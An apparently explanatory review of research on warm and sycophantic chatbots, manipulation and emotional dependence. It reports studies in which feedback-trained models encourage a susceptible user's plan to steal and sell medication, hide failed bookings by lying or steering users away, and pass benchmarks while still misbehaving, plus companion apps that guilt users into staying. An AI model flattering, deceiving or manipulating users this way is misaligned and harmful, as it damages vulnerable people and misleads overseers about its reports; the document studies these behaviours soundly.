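Companies increasingly train chatbots to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this changes more than their style. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be more empathetic and informal without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

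The warm models gave more wrong answers, by 7.4 percentage points on average. On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models under harsher conditions.) The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user disclosed a feeling, an attitude towards the chatbot or a mistaken belief, and the gap changed:

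| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the three researchers work, gives an example of such an error. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one described coughing as "an interesting response" and then called it fascinating.

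Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those three did about as well as the originals or better. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, also increased errors, but by a smaller amount and not consistently.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the cause. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added the control they thought was missing, the original replies with no change of tone. Training on these replies reduced accuracy at least as much as training on the warm versions. Llama's accuracy on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with either set. A DeepSeek model's score on trivia fell from 49% to 35% with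 the original replies, but only to 44% with the warm ones. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. The cold-trained models that kept their accuracy were GPT-4o and two others with 32 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Two of the three models in the newer experiment had only 8 billion, and may be easier to damage. General damage also doesn't readily explain why the gap grew when the user was sad but not when they were angry or happy.

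Some of the newer data also point to warmth. When Shi and colleagues used a smaller training set that matched the tests, warm training lowered scores only slightly on most of them. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm versions of the three models lost 23, 9 and 13 points. Versions with a tone suited to each task, such as firm for mistaken beliefs and warm for emotional support, lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6. The test has only 125 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the warm version did worse than the task-suited one in all three models.

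Warmth probably causes some errors, but how many depends a good deal on how and where a company applies it. A chatbot can comfort a bereaved user and still be direct about a dose of paracetamol. An instruction to be warm in every reply cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%, whereas an instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of any that Shi and colleagues tried.

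### Advice that takes the user's side

Quarrels have no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in the journal Science, therefore measured how often a model explicitly endorses what the user has done or plans to do. They tested 11 models on three collections of messages:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher.
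- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is at fault in a conflict, all chosen because the vote had gone against the writer, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

The main reported result is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points and the relative increase much larger. The Decoder describes one of the forum posts, whose writer hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park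 had provided no bins.

The forum figure is weaker evidence than it appears. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to reply to these posts with only a verdict, and random guessing would have sided with the writer half the time. A model that is bad at judging quarrels could score 51% without favouring the user. The general requests are stronger evidence because they can be compared with a human rate, although the percentages exclude replies that took no explicit stance. For the median model, this left 885 of the replies to 3,027 requests. Counting the excluded replies in various ways did not change the pattern.

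The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The table shows how much the flattering version changed these ratings on seven-point scales.

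| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, probably because they knew far more about the quarrel than the chatbot did. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. A friendly tone did not change participants' judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

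Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it somewhat more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to this trust and intention to return. Cheng and colleagues did not follow participants to see whether they came back or struggled to stop.

The main difficulty is that the live chat compared flattery with condemnation. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference in their effects could come from flattery making people more stubborn, condemnation making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The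 disputes in the live chat were also deliberately ambiguous, and nobody established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have owed no apology.

Two later projects used milder comparisons and found smaller effects or none. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that laid out several perspectives. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict once, the flattering version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. In a separate three-week study, it did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral version did, but it strengthened their intention to follow its advice. When 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mainly because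 they felt it understood them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, added a group that consulted no chatbot. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Before deciding, they indicated which way they were leaning. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for that side than against it. Yet chatbot users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the opposite.

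Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by suggesting that even slanted advice contains information, and that users allow for the slant. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot made people more accurate. When they instructed the chatbot to flatter more, it brought people's views less close together, but still left them no further apart than having no chatbot. Users also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, so there seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy.

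This is the best evidence against the idea that one-sided advice always leaves people worse off than no advice, but it may not apply to a person in distress. Deciding how to split money with a stranger doesn't threaten anyone's self-image, and participants in an experiment have no particular reason to want one answer. People who used AI less than weekly also moved less from their starting positions, which is consistent with the suspicion that allowing for the slant takes practice. Researchers still need to run an experiment on real quarrels in which some participants talk to a flattering chatbot, some to a neutral one and some to nobody.

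### From a wrong answer to harm

False information can most obviously injure someone when it concerns health. Diel and colleagues found that, in studies using written cases, chatbots' replies to mental health questions fell short of clinical standards. A user's insistence can also affect the answer. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a test of ten models in medical dialogues where the user objected more and more forcefully. How well the models held to their answers depended on the clinical task and on how the user's pressure was met.

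Eating disorders show why chatbot advice should not be judged on accuracy alone. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of how patients use chatbots, cites Reddit posts by people who use generative AI to manage eating disorders and other conditions. Suppose a woman with anorexia asks for a strict meal plan and calls it a healthy reset. The chatbot might count every calorie correctly and produce a plan suitable for someone who needed to lose weight. But it would have accepted her description of the plan and left out a dietitian's warning that such a diet could be dangerous for someone with anorexia. The posts show that people seek this kind of help, but not how often the replies are dangerous. Clinicians would have to grade replies to realistic questions to find that out.

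Even a reliable error rate would not give the amount of harm. Someone has to believe the wrong answer and act on it, and the result has to be worse than what would have happened otherwise. If the same share of people act on bad advice wherever it comes from, then

extra people acting on bad advice = people asking × share who act × (chatbot's error rate − error rate of the alternative)

Whether a chatbot does more harm than good depends partly on where people would otherwise have gone for advice. In a hypothetical example, a thousand people ask a chatbot about stopping a drug, it misleads 10% of them, and a fifth of those misled act on the answer, which makes 20 people. If they would all otherwise have asked a pharmacist who is wrong 2% of the time, and the same share acted on bad advice, only 4 would have done so, so the chatbot adds 16. If they would have relied on a web forum that is wrong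 15% of the time, 30 would have done so, so the chatbot reduces the number by 10.

Kahlon and colleagues report a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025. Of those surveyed, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of that group called the advice somewhat or very helpful. Kahlon and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' flattering tone partly explains the high ratings. The ratings don't show whether the advice was good, but they suggest that few of these young people were suspicious of the answers.

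Warning users about flattery may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not measurably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, though the results can't rule out a small benefit. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything measured.

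There is less evidence about how people act. The experiments mostly recorded what people intended to do, and the messages in which they could apologise were addressed to imaginary opponents. Clinicians do see some consequences. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey that Kahlon and colleagues cite, 30% of 1,200 psychologists reported patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves before seeking help. Some of those diagnoses may have been right, and these patients did go on to see a psychologist.

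The survey of young Americans suggests that chatbots don't simply replace doctors. Those who had asked a chatbot for advice were more likely than the others to have discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months, with odds about 1.9 times as high after adjustment. This probably reflects greater need, and many of them therefore had a professional who could have corrected a chatbot's mistake. But 63.3% of the young people who used chatbots this way had told nobody about it, so any doctor they saw had no chance to correct the advice.

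The man might have stopped taking his antidepressant that day even if the chatbot had not agreed, though a better reply might have persuaded him to ring his doctor first. If he was undecided and would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, the chatbot's agreement could have led him to stop. A chat log alone would rarely show which was the case.

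## Manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that gets around a person's judgement. Persuasion, by contrast, gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. A chatbot that wrongly tells a man he can stop his antidepressant today has misled him, but not necessarily manipulated him.

Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot whether it is too late to quit. If the chatbot explains how much quitting would lower his risk of a heart attack and he decides to try, it has persuaded him. If it praises his willpower, it has flattered him, and if it gets the risk wrong, it has made an error. If it plays on his fear of falling behind younger colleagues until he drops the idea of quitting, most people would call that manipulation. Flattery and false statements can also be used to manipulate someone, so the wording of a reply isn't always enough to tell whether it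 is manipulative.

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. A popular version of the first idea defines manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. But guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation, and their targets almost always notice them.

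Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, whether or not it is hidden, creates other problems. People believe most of what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out, but that doesn't make ordinary testimony manipulative. A guilt trip is manipulative even though the person can still think. "Bypassing" therefore has to include exploiting a weakness in someone's judgement as well as avoiding their judgement altogether. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement, which might play on users' worries about their bodies or withhold information about the risks of exercising too much.

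### Whether manipulation requires intent

People who manipulate others usually mean to, but it is much less clear that a language model means anything by its replies, and its makers may not have wanted it to manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, only if its behaviour comes from something like planning how to reach an objective. Researchers can often work out the incentive from how a company trains its model, but they have no agreed test for such planning.

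Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives an account of manipulation that does not require intent. Under this account, behaviour is manipulative if it influences people by bypassing their rational decision-making and exists partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The second condition excludes cases such as that of Daniel, who is three months sober when he sees a stranger who looks like his former drinking partner and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him, since the stranger does not look that way because of the effect it has. An algorithm that shows people enraging videos because such videos kept earlier viewers watching meets both conditions, even if its engineer expected it to find videos people would like.

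This definition suits chatbots well. Its "because" has a concrete meaning in preference training, which makes replies more common when they win approval. If some of those replies won approval by exploiting a weakness in people's judgement, the trained chatbot manipulates, whatever its makers intended. The same applies when a company picks the version of a model that brings back the most users.

Some philosophers would resist extending the concept of manipulation to chatbots. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that one often can't find behind the algorithms that select social media content, and concludes that manipulation is the wrong way to analyse their influence. For legal purposes, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system based on its designers, the product's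 purpose, its user or its foreseeable effects. The last of these resembles negligence. After OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025, a company that trains on thumbs-up clicks would struggle to argue that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely without her. If manipulation must be hidden, the case is hard to classify, because the appeal is open and the only things hidden from her are that the program probably feels no loneliness and that the company may profit if she stays. If manipulation is trickery, the answer depends on whether she believes the claim, but she could feel a pang without believing it, as many people do for characters they know are artificial. If manipulation is pressure, the reply clearly counts, but so would the same words from a husband who really was lonely, and many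 people would consider it fair for him to say them.

On the selection account, whether the sentence is manipulation depends on where it came from. If the model copied it from romantic fiction, it is a false statement that happens to move her. If training made such sentences common because earlier users stayed when they read them, the chatbot is manipulating her. (If an employee wrote the line into the chatbot's instructions to keep people online, the employee is manipulating her in the ordinary way.) The same words can therefore be manipulation in one app and not in another. The distinction makes no difference to the woman who loses an hour's sleep, but engineers can test for it by no longer rewarding the chatbot when users stay. If that reward made such sentences common, the sentence should become rarer.

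### Training a model on susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first demonstration that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to single out susceptible people. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new model until ratings stopped rising. They did this separately in four settings:

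| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or violence | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails, out of the user's sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or neglecting medication | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
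| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wrote that she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

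At first every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic because many people who ask for help with gambling would be appalled by them. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded sound advice. They gave the chatbot a short profile of each user, which suggested that susceptible users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

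Suppose 98% of users give +1 for honesty and −1 for validation, and the other 2% do the reverse. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that validates everyone averages −0.96. One that tells the groups apart and gives each what it likes averages 1.00, the highest score possible. Training to maximise the average score therefore rewards targeting, but the score is only 0.04 higher than for honesty with everyone, which a company could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality.

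Real chatbots have to infer who is susceptible. Let p be the probability that a particular user is susceptible, given the information available to the chatbot. The average reward is then 1 − 2p for honesty and 2p − 1 for validation, so validation has the higher average reward only when p is above one half. If 2% of all users are susceptible, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise p above one half. A profile that describes someone as gullible might do so, but a sad message at midnight probably would not. The threshold falls if susceptible users rate more often, because training counts ratings rather than people, or if they reward validation more strongly.

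Williams and colleagues tested other cues on an even mix of the two groups. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target the people who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation, it also behaved harmfully towards some users who never rewarded this. In that test, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

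One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour even before the safety examples were added. The therapy model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model.

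The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but the therapy model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The researchers had explicitly instructed the filter that hiding an error from the user counts as deception, but it often missed this gentler steering.

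When the researchers let a trained therapy model write private notes before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice in them as good for the user, and quite often endorsed deceiving users for the users' own benefit. This resembles intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply, and the researchers needed an extreme prompt to get more than vague remarks.

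No real people took part in the experiment. The researchers set up the susceptible users to reward harmful replies, and the profiles gave the model a cue that real conversations may lack. The main model was tiny by commercial standards, although similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit a small susceptible group when that group's ratings reward harmful replies, but it does not show how often real ratings do so.

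Later evidence addresses parts of the mechanism. OpenAI's April 2025 update and Meta's experiments with thumbs-up clicks both linked real users' approval to sycophancy, but this was sycophancy towards users in general. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. Those chatbots had the incentives from the start, so the work shows that hidden steering can affect people, but not that training on approval produces it.

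### When users say goodbye

Companion apps are a natural place to look for manipulation because many users say goodbye before leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. They then tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. They ran this test 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

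| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast. With Flourish, the average is 31.2%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 8% of replies from the other five apps implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as when a companion says it will be lonely.

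In the abstract, De Freitas and colleagues call these "1,200 real farewells", but the apps were not talking to real users. The audit also can't show whether the apps behave this way because of training, the developers' instructions or something else, and the researchers leave that question open. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its maker had published its method of optimising for engagement two years earlier, so engagement training may not explain the differences. Some replies, such as one in which a character grabs the user's arm, read like lines from romantic fiction.

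In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot built for the study for 15 minutes, then chose a farewell message. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
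| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer, but the plea of need, which most resembled the lonely companion, had the smallest effect. Guilt did not explain any of the increases. The hint kept people by making them curious, and the other replies worked partly by making people angry, so that they wrote back to object. Many people were just being polite. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people said again that they were leaving.

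In a second experiment, with 1,160 adults representative of the US population, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, and people who received it expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who received a neutral goodbye. This supports calling the hint manipulation, since it kept people talking without the prospect of more enjoyment. Still, the largest effect in the first experiment added less than a minute and a half to a single conversation with a chatbot that participants had just met. That is little cause for concern, and the experiments don't show what happens when a companion chatbot does this every night.

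In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and said how they would react to an app that sent it. The replies that pleaded need or described grabbing the user's arm made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others. The hint had neither effect, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Customer complaints would therefore tend to eliminate the clumsy guilt trips and leave the most effective tactic in place.

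All these participants came from general samples of adults. De Freitas and colleagues left adolescents and people attached to their AI companions for future research. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas suggests that a chatbot that acts distressed appeals to people's urge to look after others, so that leaving means both giving up a comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. If so, acting distressed should work much better on users attached to the chatbot than on strangers to it. He expects adolescents, and older people who have lost family or pets, to be especially susceptible. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper does not test either experimentally.

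### Influence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* deals more directly with the people at greatest risk. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. This is broader than manipulation because it covers possible effects on the user whatever the reason for the chatbot's behaviour.

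About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, including some in which Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. At that rate, the researchers calculate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

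Some users seemed to have been harmed already. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, and some regretted it immediately. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who never came back to report what happened. The software's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the software could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

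Most of this is probably not manipulation. Users typically asked for the verdict or the script, and Claude most often distorted beliefs by endorsing what the user already thought. The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential, but this doesn't show that Claude targeted vulnerable people. Vulnerable users may ask different questions, and the same software rated both the user's state and Claude's replies from the same text. To test for targeting, researchers could send the chatbot identical requests with different user profiles, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did for factual accuracy.

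In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values, presumably because many already regretted it. Real users therefore sometimes reward the kind of reply that simulated users rewarded in the study by Williams and colleagues, and they are least likely to object when they don't know that anything has gone wrong.

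The researchers also tested an alternative to training on raw clicks, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Unlike users, who seemed to like such answers, the reward model did not favour them, but it did not reliably steer Claude away from them either.

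## Emotional dependence

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they still feel a need for it after it has stopped benefiting them, or when it crowds out other people and activities. Feeling the need is not enough to count as dependence, because people can also have healthy needs, such as for glasses or close family.

Heavy use, affection and reasonable reliance can all look like dependence. A translator may work with a chatbot for six hours a day and not think about it all weekend. A widower may be fond of his companion chatbot much as he is of the characters in a radio serial. A student who panics before exams may use a chatbot to calm down each time, and then sit the exam. None of them is dependent, but a company that looked only at hours of use, endearments or requests for comfort might flag all three.

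*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes how people rely on a chatbot from what happens to them as a result. It defines overreliance as reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens the user's autonomy. Five annotators looked for signs of overreliance in 114 conversations that adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. Because the users volunteered their logs and a transcript shows harm only if it surfaces in the chat, the 10.5% is not a rate of harm among users. Still, a company that treated every sign of overreliance as harm would often be wrong.

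Research on addiction also considers loss of control. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define problematic use as use that people struggle to control and that disrupts the rest of their lives. Most dependence questionnaires measure something narrower, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot or a feeling of needing it. A high score indicates a strong bond, but not whether it still benefits the person.

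### Liking, wanting and the housebound user

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the pull to seek it out or continue. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may feel driven to play a machine that he stopped enjoying years ago. Researchers treat this separation as a warning sign because it means something other than enjoyment keeps the person coming back. It doesn't prove there is a problem, since the excitement of a new friendship also fades while the attachment grows, and most people would call that healthy. When enjoyment fades, the important question is whether the person gets something else from the experience, such as support or being understood.

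A woman of 70 whose lung disease keeps her in her flat might talk to a chatbot for three hours a day and have no other daily conversation. She might tell it things she tells nobody else and be distraught if it vanished, so she would score high on any questionnaire about separation. But if the conversations still cheer her up and don't keep her from anyone, she is not emotionally dependent under the definition above, because the chatbot only gives her some of the company she lacks.

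That would change if a neighbour offered to visit on Tuesdays and she refused because she preferred the chatbot, or if she kept returning to the conversations even though they had begun to leave her feeling flat. Nobody could tell this from her hours of use alone. Someone would also have to know who else might talk to her, and the company running the chatbot has no reliable way to find out.

The definition doesn't make clear what counts as a "benefit". The chatbot may cheer her up every evening and leave her no less lonely after a month. If an evening's relief is enough, hardly anyone who keeps using a chatbot is dependent. But if a benefit has to last, most television doesn't provide one either. It is probably best to compare the chatbot with the other ways she could actually spend the time, and ask whether one of them would leave her better off over several months. Her alternatives may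 be few and poor, so a trial in healthy adults who have friends to ring is a weak guide to her case.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on attachment so far. The same 2,028 British adults whose survey answers gave the 33% figure for emotional use of AI talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

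The researchers varied the model's warmth by changing its internal activity instead of telling it to be friendly. They found a pattern in that activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of caring about the user, and added or subtracted it at a chosen strength, λ (lambda). At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual, at −0.5 and −1 it was colder and more formal, and at 0.5 and 1 it was warmer. About 400 people used each setting. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British policy, and to use a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results.

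The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The warm chatbots' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, which could be chance | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
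| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and the end |

People gradually came to like the warm chatbots less and the cold ones more. Meanwhile, they grew sadder at separation, which is the main measure of wanting that Kirk and colleagues use. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations would see roughly the 11-point lead that warm chatbots had on the first day, and would overestimate how much people will value warmth a month later.

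Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a program that talks effusively about its feelings puts people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose each year, with the typical 2025 model corresponding to a λ of about 0.28. Since enjoyment and attachment peaked at the same setting, a company that adjusted warmth only to please users would also come close to maximizing their attachment.

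The warm settings probably also made the model more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range, from λ = −1.5 to 1.5, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to agreement rather than to warmth.

Kirk and colleagues then looked for people whose liking and wanting had changed in opposite directions. For each person, they estimated whether wanting (sadness at separation from the chatbot) and liking (how likeable and engaging the person found it) rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming.

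The 23% is a share of everyone in the trial, including people given the coldest chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many people warm chatbots made dependent. It is also no higher than expected by chance. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, both would occur in about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41).

Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because chance affects warm and cold groups alike. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm, meaning how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

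number needed to harm = 1 / (r₁ − r₀)

For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of the warm group showed the pattern, against 21% of the cold group. When people had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, as users of companion apps typically do, there was about one more case for every 11 people, or roughly 27% against 18% in the comparison group.

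"Harm" is the standard epidemiological term, but nobody diagnosed the participants with anything. Each week, they felt sadder that the conversations were over and rated the chatbot lower. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, and people can feel a little sad at the end of even an evening class they no longer enjoyed. The loss of access less easily explains the difference between warm and cold chatbots, since both groups faced it.

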